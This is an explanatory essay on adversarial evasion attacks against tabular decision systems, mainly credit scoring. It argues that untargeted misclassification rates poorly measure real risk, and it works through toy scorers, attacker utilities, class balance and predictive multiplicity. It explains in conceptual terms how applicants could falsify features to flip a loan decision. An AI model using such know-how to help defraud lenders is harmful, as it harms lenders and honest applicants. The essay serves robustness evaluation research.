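# Adversarial attacks on tabular decision systems: how well untargeted misclassification measures risk

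## Tabular decision systems and how their inputs can be attacked

A tabular decision system consists of a model that takes a row of named features, such as an applicant's income and debts, and a rule that turns the model's output into a decision. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse loans, payment companies use them to stop fraud, and hospitals use them to rank patients. Anyone who wants a different decision has a reason to alter the row, and researchers study how easily that could work. They usually take a trained model, change rows from a test set by small amounts, and count how often the prediction becomes wrong. Judging the danger to a working system from that count is harder, and requires first knowing what the system does with a row.

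### From a row to a decision

In credit scoring, the row is a loan application. The model combines its features into a number, the score. Comparing the score with a threshold gives a class, which for a loan is a prediction that the borrower will repay or default. The lender then acts on the class. A toy scorer with two features is enough to follow the steps:

score = 3 × income − 4 × debt + 0.5

Both features run from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest value in the lender's data and 1 is the highest. The lender approves applicants who score zero or more. Applicant P has an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.5, which gives 1.2 − 2.0 + 0.5 = −0.3, so the lender refuses the loan. Applicant Q has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.4, which gives 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.4, so the lender approves it. Suppose both decisions are correct, so P would have defaulted and Q will repay.

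Many models output something closer to a probability. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write the general form as a function f(x) between 0 and 1, with a row assigned to the positive class when f(x) exceeds 1/2. The toy scorer fits this form once its score is passed through the logistic function, which maps any number into that range. P's −0.3 becomes 0.43, Q's 0.4 becomes 0.60, and the threshold of zero becomes one half.

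The lender chooses the threshold, whichever model it uses. US banks set cut-off scores according to how much risk they are willing to take, and they use the score at different stages of the process, according to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) from the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. A cautious bank that required 0.5 would refuse Q with the same model and the same row. Staff can also overrule the score, and the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, tells managers to review how those overrides perform.

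In other systems, the score almost determines the decision. The German agency SCHUFA supplies credit scores to banks, which make the loan decisions themselves. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the score alone is already an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Someone who shifts such a score has more or less shifted the decision, which is not yet true if a loan officer will review the score.

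In fraud detection, the row describes a payment, and the system blocks the payment or sends it to an investigator if the score is high enough. In medical triage, the row holds a patient's measurements, and the predicted risk helps staff decide whom to treat first.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. It leaves the model unchanged, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the model's training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists 2004 work on linear spam filters among the early cases. These filters are the same kind of model as the toy loan scorer. Image researchers took up the idea about a decade later, and much of today's vocabulary comes from them.

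He, Ouyang and colleagues give the standard definitions in *TabAttackBench*, a comparison of attacks on tabular models. The perturbation set of a row x, written Δ(x), contains every altered version of x that the evaluation allows the attacker to submit. An adversarial example for x is a row x̃ in Δ(x) for which f(x̃) ≠ y, where f now stands for the predicted class and y is the true class of x. The model must also have classified x correctly, so f(x) = y. Otherwise, the definition would include errors the model makes without an attack.

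In most experiments a single number fixes the size of the set. This is the budget, ε, the largest change allowed, and it needs a distance to go with it. The L-infinity distance between two rows is the largest change in any one feature. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

L∞ = max |x̃ⱼ − xⱼ| over all features j

L2 = √( Σⱼ (x̃ⱼ − xⱼ)² )

If P reports an income of 0.45 instead of 0.40 and a debt of 0.45 instead of 0.50, the score becomes 1.35 − 1.80 + 0.5 = 0.05, and the scorer approves. This moves P by 0.05 in L-infinity distance and about 0.071 in L2 distance. With a budget of ε = 0.05, P has an adversarial example under L-infinity but not under L2. P needs to raise the score by 0.30 to be approved. The L-infinity set is a square around P, and its best corner raises the score by (3 + 4) × 0.05 = 0.35. The L2 set is a disc, and the best point on its rim raises the score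 by only √(3² + 4²) × 0.05 = 0.25.

The scale matters just as much. Researchers commonly use min-max scaling, which sets each column's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1, so that ε is a fraction of the column's range. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. Annual income in the raw data ranged from 0 to 8,706,582 dollars, with a median of 64,000. Over that range, an ε of 0.01 would let an applicant add about 87,000 dollars to their income, more than most of the applicants earn. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling, which presumably lowers this figure by an amount that depends on their cutoff.

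Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model. For the toy scorer, that means knowing the weights 3 and −4, which show that a cut in reported debt raises the score more than an equal rise in reported income. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, which may be a score or just a refusal, and has to learn by submitting varied inputs. Other attackers have partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is few for a script but many for a person applying for a loan.

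### How a table differs from an image

A small budget makes sense for images because every pixel is the same kind of quantity on the same scale, and slight enough changes leave the picture looking the same to a person. The true class therefore stays the same, and nobody notices the tampering. Small changes to a table do not guarantee either result.

Tabular data mixes numbers, such as income, with categories, such as loan purpose. Most of the attacked models need numerical inputs, so researchers convert categories by one-hot encoding, which creates one column for each possible value and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If the possible purposes are car, home and medical, a car loan becomes (1, 0, 0). In the Adult dataset, which He and colleagues use, this turns eight categorical features into 99 columns, alongside six numerical ones.

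Standard distance measures work poorly on one-hot columns. The values (0.95, 0.05, 0) don't describe a real loan, yet their L-infinity distance from a car loan, (1, 0, 0), is only 0.05. Switching from a car loan to a home loan, (0, 1, 0), is a change of 1 by L-infinity distance, or √2 by L2. An evaluation that sets an L-infinity budget below 1 and adds no further rule therefore allows impossible blends of loan purposes but no switch from one real purpose to another. Niewzwaag and colleagues prevented fractional categories by masking columns in their gradient-based attacks and swapping whole categories in their random-noise attack.

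Some features are fixed, meaning that an attacker cannot change them. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) gives a patient's blood type, a customer's transaction history, height and home address as examples. Niewzwaag and colleagues, however, let the attacker alter the zip code, along with income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance and usage of revolving credit, and the purpose of the loan. Moving house is hard, but typing a different address into a form is easy if nobody checks it, so which features are fixed depends on what the lender verifies. An attack algorithm from image research may change any feature unless someone specifies which ones are fixed. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), Zhipeng He and co-authors generated 6,513 altered rows from the Adult dataset for each pairing of attack and model and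 counted how many had a changed race, sex or marital status.

Columns also constrain one another. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a credit file, where total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. Mathov and colleagues give the example of a year of birth later than the year of death, where each value is fine by itself. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *Tabular Bench* that a monitoring system may reject a row whose features contradict each other. They also note that lenders compute further features internally, out of the applicant's sight, so an outsider may not know all the columns. A feasible row is one that could exist, given the feature types, the fixed features and these relations.

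Finally, most people can say what a photograph shows, but few can tell from a line of a credit file whether the borrower will default. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces the ordinary viewer with an expert, who studies the applicant's salary but pays little attention to the number of pets. Its attack concentrates changes in the columns the expert neglects. The fraud study *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) similarly assumes that human investigators check some fields of a payment more often than others, and that a careful attacker avoids the fields they check most.

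Kireev and colleagues doubt that imperceptibility is meaningful for tabular data. It is unclear whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, counts as imperceptible. A fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector with an obvious change has still taken the money. They would instead consider what the change costs the attacker. This seems right, at least for systems where no person reviews the transaction before the payment goes through.

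An example from He and colleagues shows how much attacks on tables can differ from attacks on images. They alter three numbers in a row from German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. The duration of the loan goes from 24 months to 31.3, the amount from 2,384 marks to 4,606, and the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. The prediction changes from no default to default. He and colleagues describe such changes as minor yet realistic, but the altered applicant is more than five years younger and is asking for nearly twice as much money. Such an applicant may well be a worse risk, in which case the new prediction is not a mistake.

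### Counting any wrong prediction

Two benchmarks cover attacks of this kind. TabularBench, from Simonetto and colleagues, evaluates more than 200 models on five tasks in finance, healthcare and security, using an attack that accounts for relations between columns. TabAttackBench, from He and colleagues (preprint 2025, journal volume dated 2026), compares five white-box attacks on four kinds of model across eleven datasets.

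In TabAttackBench, an attack succeeds when the model returns any wrong class, a goal called untargeted misclassification. He and colleagues give two reasons for choosing it. The first is practical relevance, because in tabular decision systems "any incorrect prediction can undermine reliability". The second is computational efficiency, since an untargeted attack avoids the extra work of forcing one specific outcome. Their preprint had put the first reason more strongly, as "any error can disrupt real-world systems", and illustrated the goal with a low-risk borrower whom the model comes to rate as medium or high risk.

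That illustration runs against the borrower, and so does the German Credit row. People who apply for loans generally want the opposite.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.06, P's best altered row in the toy scorer scores −0.3 + 0.42 = 0.12, and the lender approves a loan that will go bad. Q's worst altered row scores 0.4 − 0.42 = −0.02, and the lender turns away a good customer. An untargeted count treats both as successful attacks. But P had a strong reason to alter the application, while Q's rejection would require either tampering by someone else or a mistake by Q. The lender's losses in the two cases may also differ greatly. Risk usually depends on how likely each error is and how much it costs, and the count includes neither. He and colleagues defend the count as relevant and efficient, which leaves open whether it measures risk.

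## Untargeted misclassification and the other goals an attacker can have

He and colleagues took untargeted misclassification from a list of four attacker goals. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) wrote the list for neural networks, mostly with images in mind, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The goals differ in which outputs would satisfy the attacker and, in lending, in who would have a reason to attack.

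### The four goals

As before, x̃ is an altered version of a correctly classified row x, y is the true class and f is the predicted class. The model's confidence in class y is p_y.

| Goal | Success condition |
|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | p_y(x̃) < p_y(x) |
| Untargeted misclassification | f(x̃) ≠ y |
| Targeted misclassification | f(x̃) = t, for a chosen class t ≠ y |
| Source-target misclassification | y = s and f(x̃) = t, for a chosen pair of classes s ≠ t |

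Confidence reduction can succeed without changing any decision. The toy scorer gives P, the applicant who would default, a 57% chance of defaulting. If P overstates income by 0.02, the score rises from −0.30 to −0.24 and the chance of default falls to 56%. The lender still refuses the loan, so P gains only if someone looks at the score, such as a loan officer who reviews near misses. Any drop in confidence counts as success, so a tester would have to set a minimum drop for the number of successful attacks to mean much.

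Papernot and colleagues distinguished targeted from source-target attacks by their starting point. A targeted attacker could make an input from nothing, such as a set of speckles that the network classifies as a digit. A source-target attacker altered an existing image of one digit until the network classified it as another. In lending, the counterpart of the speckles would be an application from a person who doesn't exist. In the version used by He and colleagues, every attack starts from a real, correctly classified row, so a source-target attacker is one who also chooses the true class to attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the two terms as names for the same goal.

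In computer security, "targeted" can also describe the choice of victim. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, uses separate terms for the victim and the error. An attack is targeted if it aims at particular samples and indiscriminate if it aims at any sample. An error is specific if the attacker wants one particular class and generic if any wrong class will do. Someone who wants one named customer put in any wrong class is therefore making a targeted attack with a generic error. He et al. use "untargeted" only for the error.

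### One wrong answer per row, two across a test set

A loan model with two classes has only one wrong answer for each row. Since P would default, the model is wrong about P exactly when it predicts repayment:

f(x̃) ≠ default ⇔ f(x̃) = repay

An untargeted attack on P therefore succeeds on the same altered rows as an attack targeted at "repay". The search is also the same, because the two confidences add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) gives this as the reason the two kinds of attack are identical for binary classifiers. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on neural networks, also calls them equivalent.

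This holds for one row at a time. Q will repay, so the only wrong answer for Q is "default". An untargeted attack on a whole test set pushes P towards approval and Q towards refusal, whereas an attack targeted at "repay" would leave Q alone. Suppose the model correctly classifies n_D defaulters and n_R repayers, and the attack flips a share r_D of those defaulters and r_R of those repayers. The pooled success rate is

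U = (n_D × r_D + n_R × r_R) / (n_D + n_R)

The untargeted success rate averages two opposite errors. Their weights depend on the make-up of the test set and the model's clean accuracy on each class, not on how many people want each error.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, observe that with more than two classes, misclassifying a sample "does not have a unique meaning". They think attacks aimed at specific errors are plausible only in that setting. That seems too strong once there is more than one row, because even with two classes, errors can then go in either direction. Malware detectors usually have two classes, and Carlini and colleagues point out that people defending them may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

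### An applicant, a saboteur and a rival

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, describe an attacker by a utility, u(y, ŷ), which is the attacker's gain when the model assigns class ŷ to a row of true class y. Three people who might attack a lender would have these gains:

| Attacker | Defaulter approved | Repayer refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant who wants the loan | 1 | 0 |
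| Saboteur who wants any error | 1 | 1 |
| Rival lender who wants good customers refused | 0 | 1 |

Only the saboteur has the untargeted goal. The applicant and the rival have source-target goals that run in opposite directions.

Attackers usually want a particular outcome, as a loan applicant does. Ehrenberg and colleagues note that research on people who game loan or hiring decisions normally assumes that everyone wants the positive outcome, so only those who should be refused work against the system. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, find that attackers also want errors in only one direction in spam, malware, insurance claims and financial fraud. A spammer, for example, wants spam to be classified as legitimate email. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, also describe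 an attacker who wants to change the legitimate label to a particular one, although their formula for success is the general untargeted one.

Some refused applicants would have repaid. They have the same motive as P to inflate their income, but if they do so and get the loan, the model's new prediction is correct. The definition given by He and colleagues excludes these applicants because the model got their original rows wrong. Carlini and colleagues mention that other papers count any change in the predicted class, which would include them. In these cases the lender has made a good loan based on false figures, and it is debatable whether that should count as a successful attack.

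The saboteur is harder to classify. Security researchers distinguish integrity violations, in which something malicious passes as legitimate, from availability violations, which deny service to legitimate users. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) notes that an availability violation can also make a classifier treat legitimate samples as malicious. In *Security Matters* (2018), an availability attack causes both kinds of error until the system is effectively unusable, which is what the saboteur wants. But the overview of attacks in *Wild Patterns* puts evasion under integrity and lists no availability attacks that work through test data. NIST also classes evasion as an integrity violation, and the availability attacks it describes work by poisoning or by increasing the model's energy use and response time.

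This is presumably because evasion works one row at a time. To make a lender's system unusable, the saboteur would have to alter many other people's applications, and someone with that much access to the lender's data could probably do more damage in simpler ways. The rival also has to alter other people's rows, for example by getting false debts onto their credit files, but might be content with a few valuable customers.

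### Three grades of risk

With three classes, the untargeted and targeted goals differ even for a single row. Suppose the lender uses the toy score to assign risk grades: high below 0, medium from 0 to just under 0.5, and low at 0.5 or above. It refuses high-risk applicants, charges medium-risk borrowers extra and gives low-risk borrowers its standard rate. Suppose also that P's true grade is high and Q's is medium, so the scorer grades both correctly.

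Under an L-infinity budget of ε, an attacker can move the score by up to 7ε in either direction. The changes of grade then need these budgets:

| Change of grade | Change in score | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|
| P, from high to medium | +0.3 | 0.043 |
| P, from high to low | +0.8 | 0.114 |
| Q, from medium to low | +0.1 | 0.014 |
| Q, from medium to high | just over −0.4 | just over 0.057 |

With a budget of 0.05, P can reach medium but not low. This counts as a success in an untargeted test but a failure in a test targeted at "low". The untargeted result is relevant if P wants a loan on any terms, but not if P can only afford the standard rate. Q can reach low but not high. The untargeted test counts this as a success too, although the change saves Q money and a rival who wanted the lender to refuse Q would have failed.

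The attack algorithm settles which way a medium-risk row goes. The untargeted attack in *Wild Patterns* looks for the x̃ that maximises

max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x̃) − p_y(x̃)

so it pursues whichever wrong class comes closest to overtaking the true one. Another method, described in *Adversarial Examples*, is to run a targeted attack for each wrong class and keep the one that needs the smallest change. When the grades are bands of a single score, the easiest wrong grade is always an adjacent one. A model that computes a separate confidence for each grade could in principle jump straight from high to low. In both cases the success rate alone leaves out which wrong grade the model gave.

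An applicant who wants a better grade, where low is best and high is worst, has what Ehrenberg and colleagues call a preference order. If the true grade is high, both wrong grades are improvements, so the untargeted goal fits. If it is medium, only a low grade is an improvement. If it is low, the applicant has nothing to gain, but an untargeted test still attacks that row.

Ehrenberg and colleagues measured how much the attacker's preferences can matter, though on images. They trained a ten-class image classifier to withstand untargeted attacks and then tested it against attackers with narrower aims. Accuracy was 45.5% when the attacker gained from any error. It averaged 58.5% when three of the nine wrong classes were useful to the attacker for each true class, and 69.9% when only one was. Many of the errors in the untargeted test would therefore have been useless to an attacker with a narrower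 aim. These percentages are not estimates for credit data, which has far fewer classes.

### Two models that change places

With two classes, pooling can reverse a comparison between models. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 200 would default. Models A and B each classify 700 of the repayers and 140 of the defaulters correctly, so both have a clean accuracy of 84% and make the same number of each kind of error. A tester then attacks each model on the 840 rows it classified correctly.

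| Rows flipped by the attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers, out of 700 | 350 (50%) | 56 (8%) |
| Defaulters, out of 140 | 14 (10%) | 112 (80%) |
| All rows, out of 840 | 364 (43.3%) | 168 (20%) |

B is more than twice as robust as A by the untargeted rate. But a defaulter who alters an application has an 80% chance of approval under B and only a 10% chance under A. This could happen if A scores most repayers just above its cut-off and most defaulters well below it, while B scores most repayers well above its cut-off and most defaulters just below it.

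Repayers make up 700 of the 840 attacked rows, so they carry five sixths of the weight in the pooled rate. A test set with more defaulters would change the result even with the same two models. The models have the same pooled rate, 35%, when defaulters make up 37.5% of the attacked rows. Above that share, A also has the better untargeted rate.

Class balance varies a good deal between real test sets. TabularBench, by Simonetto and colleagues, uses credit data with the same 80/20 split as the example, phishing data split evenly, and network traffic of which 0.7% comes from botnets. If a model classified all of that traffic correctly and an attacker then got every botnet connection past it, the pooled success rate would be 0.7%.

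The advantage of an exhaustive untargeted search is that if it finds no way to flip a row, no other misclassification attack with the same perturbation set can flip it either. This is because every error that the applicant or the rival wants also counts as a success for the saboteur. Ehrenberg and colleagues argue more generally that training against an untargeted adversary amounts to training against the worst of all possible utilities. A low untargeted success rate over a whole test set gives much less assurance. B's 168 flipped rows would be enough to include all 140 defaulters, and in this example the pooled rate would have to be below 16.7% to rule out a complete failure on defaulters.

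### The model that refuses everyone

One remedy is to attack only the critical class, whose members gain by being misclassified, but this favors a model that refuses everyone. For a lender, the critical class is the defaulters, and A then does better, with an attack success rate of 10% against 80%. A model that refuses everyone classifies all 200 defaulters correctly, and no alteration can change its answer. Its attack success rate is therefore 0% and its robust accuracy on the critical class is 100%, even though it turns away all 800 people who would have repaid.

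Raising the cut-off is enough to turn the toy scorer into such a model. Its highest score is 3.5, for an applicant with the greatest income and the least debt, so with a cut-off of 4 it would refuse every application. Smaller increases have some of the same effect. With a cut-off of 0.1 instead of 0, P can no longer get approved on a budget of 0.05, and the lender still approves Q. With the cautious bank's cut-off of 0.5, P would need a budget of about 0.114, but the lender would refuse Q.

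Pfrommer and colleagues describe the same limit for certified robustness, where the tester proves that no change within a given radius can alter the prediction. If the threshold moves far enough in favour of the sensitive class, the certified radii for that class become infinite and accuracy on the other class falls to zero.

Such models occur in practice. Simonetto and colleagues used adversarial training and synthetic data from a generator called GOGGLE to train one of their credit models, a TabNet network. It identified 100% of defaulters, but its overall accuracy was 20.1%. Defaulters make up about 20% of that dataset, so the model classified almost everyone as a defaulter. The researchers list collapsed models like this one in an appendix and exclude them from the main comparisons.

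A partial collapse is easier to miss. On the phishing data, a TabNet with adversarial training alone had a robust accuracy of 91.8% on phishing addresses, slightly above the 90.0% for STG, another type of network. Before any attack, however, this TabNet caught 99.4% of phishing addresses but had an overall accuracy of only 70%. The two classes are equal in size, so it must have been flagging about 59% of legitimate addresses. STG flagged about 22%, so most people running a filter would surely choose it.

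Pooling both classes doesn't solve this problem. Any constant model has an attack success rate of 0%, because nothing can change its output. The model that refuses everyone does have a low pooled robust accuracy, at 20%. But a model that approves everyone, including every defaulter, gets 80% in the example, ahead of 67.2% for B and 47.6% for A. Simonetto and colleagues also ended up with a model like this, a TabNet that caught no defaulters and was 79.9% accurate.

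Pfrommer and colleagues adjust each model's threshold until its clean accuracy is the same on both classes before comparing robustness on the sensitive class. This removes the advantage of refusing everyone, though a lender may have good reasons to use a different threshold. A and B can be compared fairly without adjustment because each correctly classifies 87.5% of repayers and 70% of defaulters before the attack. When models differ in clean accuracy, a tester can report clean accuracy on the other class next to the critical-class rate.

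### Which attacker each count describes

The success rate among defaulters measures the risk from applicants who would default but want the loan anyway. A lender worried about them should prefer A, as long as it also checks how many good customers each model refuses. The rate among repayers measures the risk from the rival. B is much safer against this attacker, who can flip the decision for 8% of good customers under B and 50% under A. A lender that counted only the critical class would miss the 350 repayers that a rival could get A to refuse.

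Choosing a critical class therefore means deciding who the attacker is, which is not always obvious. For their intensive-care data, Simonetto and colleagues alter the records of patients who will die to try to make the model predict survival. That error could be disastrous in triage, but the patient has no reason to want it. A patient hoping for earlier treatment would instead try to look sicker.

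The pooled untargeted rate measures the success of a saboteur who values both types of error equally and either attacks every row or picks rows at random. If this saboteur altered 100 of the 840 rows at random, about 43 of the attacks would succeed against A and about 20 against B. A saboteur who knew the models well enough to choose vulnerable rows would cause 100 errors in either.

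## Whether any wrong prediction makes a system unreliable

The first reason He and colleagues give for counting any wrong class as a success is that any incorrect prediction can undermine reliability. That is a modest statement. For the untargeted count to measure how unreliable a system is, something like this argument has to work:

1. Decisions follow predictions, so a wrong prediction leads to a wrong decision.
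2. Every wrong decision is a failure of the system.
3. The errors that an attack finds show how the system will fail in use.

Therefore, the untargeted error rate measures the system's unreliability.

He and colleagues never set the argument out like this and might reject parts of it. They come close to the third premise when they write that evasion attacks give the most immediate measure of a model's robustness in real-world decision-making.

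### Decisions that don't follow the prediction

The first premise is true of some systems. If software compares P's score with the threshold and sends out the letter, flipping the prediction flips the decision. People who make the final decision may also follow a score closely, as the banks did in the SCHUFA case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, although they were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores.

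In their own experiment, the choice of model hardly affected admissions. Admissions officers at a selective US university saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each of 19,545 applications. The researchers had trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different historical data, and the models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants. The officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Showing them the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart. But these officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. A lender that automatically refuses everyone below a threshold would get a very different result.

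If review removed the same share of both kinds of error, the untargeted rate would overstate the number of wrong decisions but still rank models correctly. But review may well catch a larger share of one kind. For example, the lender might approve loans automatically but have loan officers check every refusal. In the earlier example, attacks on model A flipped 350 repayers and 14 defaulters, while attacks on model B flipped 56 repayers and 112 defaulters. If the officers spot half of the wrongly refused repayers, 189 wrong decisions remain under A and 140 under B. If they spot more than two thirds, A produces fewer wrong decisions than B, even though its untargeted rate is more than twice B's.

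A system can also go wrong when its models are accurate. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed products with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate would not fix them.

### Whether every wrong decision is a failure

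Zhao (2026) says in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a system fails when it does not provide the required service. If a lender requires the correct class for every applicant, every misclassification is a failure. The second premise is then true by definition, but only for such a lender. In Zhao's example, the operator of a customer-support chatbot grades failures by severity and decides whether to accept the chatbot based only on failures of grade 3 or higher, such as materially wrong billing advice.

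Safety engineers make similar distinctions. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat labeling a red traffic light green as a safety-critical error, and labeling a green light red as a performance error. They would count only the errors that affect safety when assessing a claim about safety. A lender could likewise grade its errors by cost.

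An error that costs the lender little can still harm the applicant. If the lender refuses Q, it loses some interest, but Q may lose a house. Applicants may also have a complaint that doesn't depend on the size of the loss or on anyone attacking the system. Suppose applicant R has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.5, which gives a score of exactly 0, so the lender approves the loan. Applicant S has the same debt but an income of 0.499, which gives a score of −0.003, so the lender refuses. R and S are practically identical, so S could fairly ask why only R got the loan.

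Whenever an untargeted attack flips a row, it has found a pair like this, two similar rows that the model treats differently. One could therefore read the success rate as the share of applicants who have a close neighbour, possibly hypothetical, who gets the opposite decision. On this reading it doesn't matter whether the attack started from R or from S, which is probably the best defence of counting both directions together.

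Any cut-off will separate some possible applicants who are nearly identical. When features vary continuously, a lender can avoid this only by giving everyone the same answer. S's complaint is therefore partly about having a threshold at all, and a lender that must refuse somebody needs one. A low untargeted rate would mean that few applicants are close to the threshold, which is useful to know but would not help S.

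### When the choice of model decides

S would have a stronger complaint if the lender could have used another, equally accurate model that would have approved the loan. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models that perform almost equally well make conflicting predictions. Its smallest example has 100 people in four groups of 25 and two features that are each 0 or 1. The groups (0, 1) and (1, 0) belong to the positive class, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the negative class. No linear model can classify all four groups correctly, but there are four linear models that each misclassify only one group, a different one for each model. All four models are therefore 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree about 50 people, and everyone's prediction depends on which model is used.

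Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways, starting from a baseline model and all the competing models whose error rate is within a chosen tolerance of it:

- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to a single competing model.

On data from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a tolerance of one percentage point gave an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and pretrial release, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed by race in the data on violent rearrest, at 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) found that changing only the random seed used in training produced conflicting scores,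 and that accuracy and group fairness figures can hide this problem.

The figures from Marx and colleagues are worst cases, because their method searches for the models that disagree most with the baseline. When they trained 1,100 logistic regression models in the ordinary way, ambiguity on the COMPAS data fell to 10% and discrepancy to 7%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, using data on about 17,500 releases. Its similarly accurate models agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case. The measured arbitrariness seems to depend heavily on the data and on how thoroughly one searches for models that disagree.

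An untargeted attack can miss this kind of arbitrariness completely, because it changes the row and keeps the model, whereas multiplicity concerns a change of model with the row left alone. Suppose the lender has a second scorer that is just as accurate:

score = 4 × income − 3 × debt − 0.3

The second scorer refuses P and approves Q, as the first does. An applicant T, with income and debt both at 0.9, scores −0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, an attack can move either score by at most 0.35, so it cannot flip T's result under either scorer. T is robust by this test, yet whether T gets the loan depends on which scorer the lender chose. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, also distinguish multiplicity from uncertainty and variance, two other ways to study arbitrary decisions.

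Arbitrariness is also different from error. When the two scorers disagree about T, one of them is right, and T could object to the way the lender decided even if the refusal was correct. The suggested remedies for arbitrariness accept more errors in a person's favour to avoid errors against them. Singh and Castillo give each inmate the lowest risk level that any of the similarly accurate models assigns. Marx and colleagues suggest considering a favourable prediction for people whose predictions conflict. So people who take arbitrariness seriously still have reason to care which way an error goes.

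### Failures per use

The case for the third premise is that an adversarial example is an actual input on which the model fails, and someone could submit it. A tester who finds many such inputs has learned something true about the system, and might conclude that a system with more of them will fail more often.

Software engineers have also asked whether any bug makes a program unreliable. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. The number of bugs removed can therefore be a misleading measure of how much reliability has improved.

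Reliability engineers define reliability as the ability to work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For a system that handles separate requests, such as loan applications, the basic measure is the probability of failure per request. If this is 1% and failures are independent, the chance of handling the next 100 requests correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The probability of failure depends on which requests arrive. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an operational profile as a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in use. Two lenders with the same model can have different failure rates because different people apply to them.

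A test designed to find errors doesn't usually estimate how often they will occur. Zhao compares testing to find errors to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard, and testing to estimate their frequency to the driving exam. Adversarial attacks are much more like the lesson. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn that testers are likely to waste their budget on adversarial examples that users would rarely or never submit, and propose searching where real inputs are common.

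The usual success criterion makes this worse, because it counts an attack as successful if any allowed change to a row causes an error. A row that the model gets wrong under one in a million allowed changes counts the same as a row it gets wrong under half of them. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, recommends measuring the probability that a random change within the budget causes an error, at least for systems that nobody is attacking. He considers the worst case relevant mainly to security.

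### Weighting robustness by what arrives

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine this kind of robustness with an operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, each of which should contain only one true class. For each cell i they estimate λᵢ, the probability that the model misclassifies a random input from that cell, and Opᵢ, the probability that the next input will come from it. The probability that the model misclassifies the next input is then

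λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here is an example with invented numbers and only four cells:

| Cell | Share of applications (Opᵢ) | Misclassified within the cell (λᵢ) | Opᵢ × λᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the threshold | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Just above it | 10% | 8% | 0.80% |
| Just below it | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |
| Far below it | 25% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.91% |

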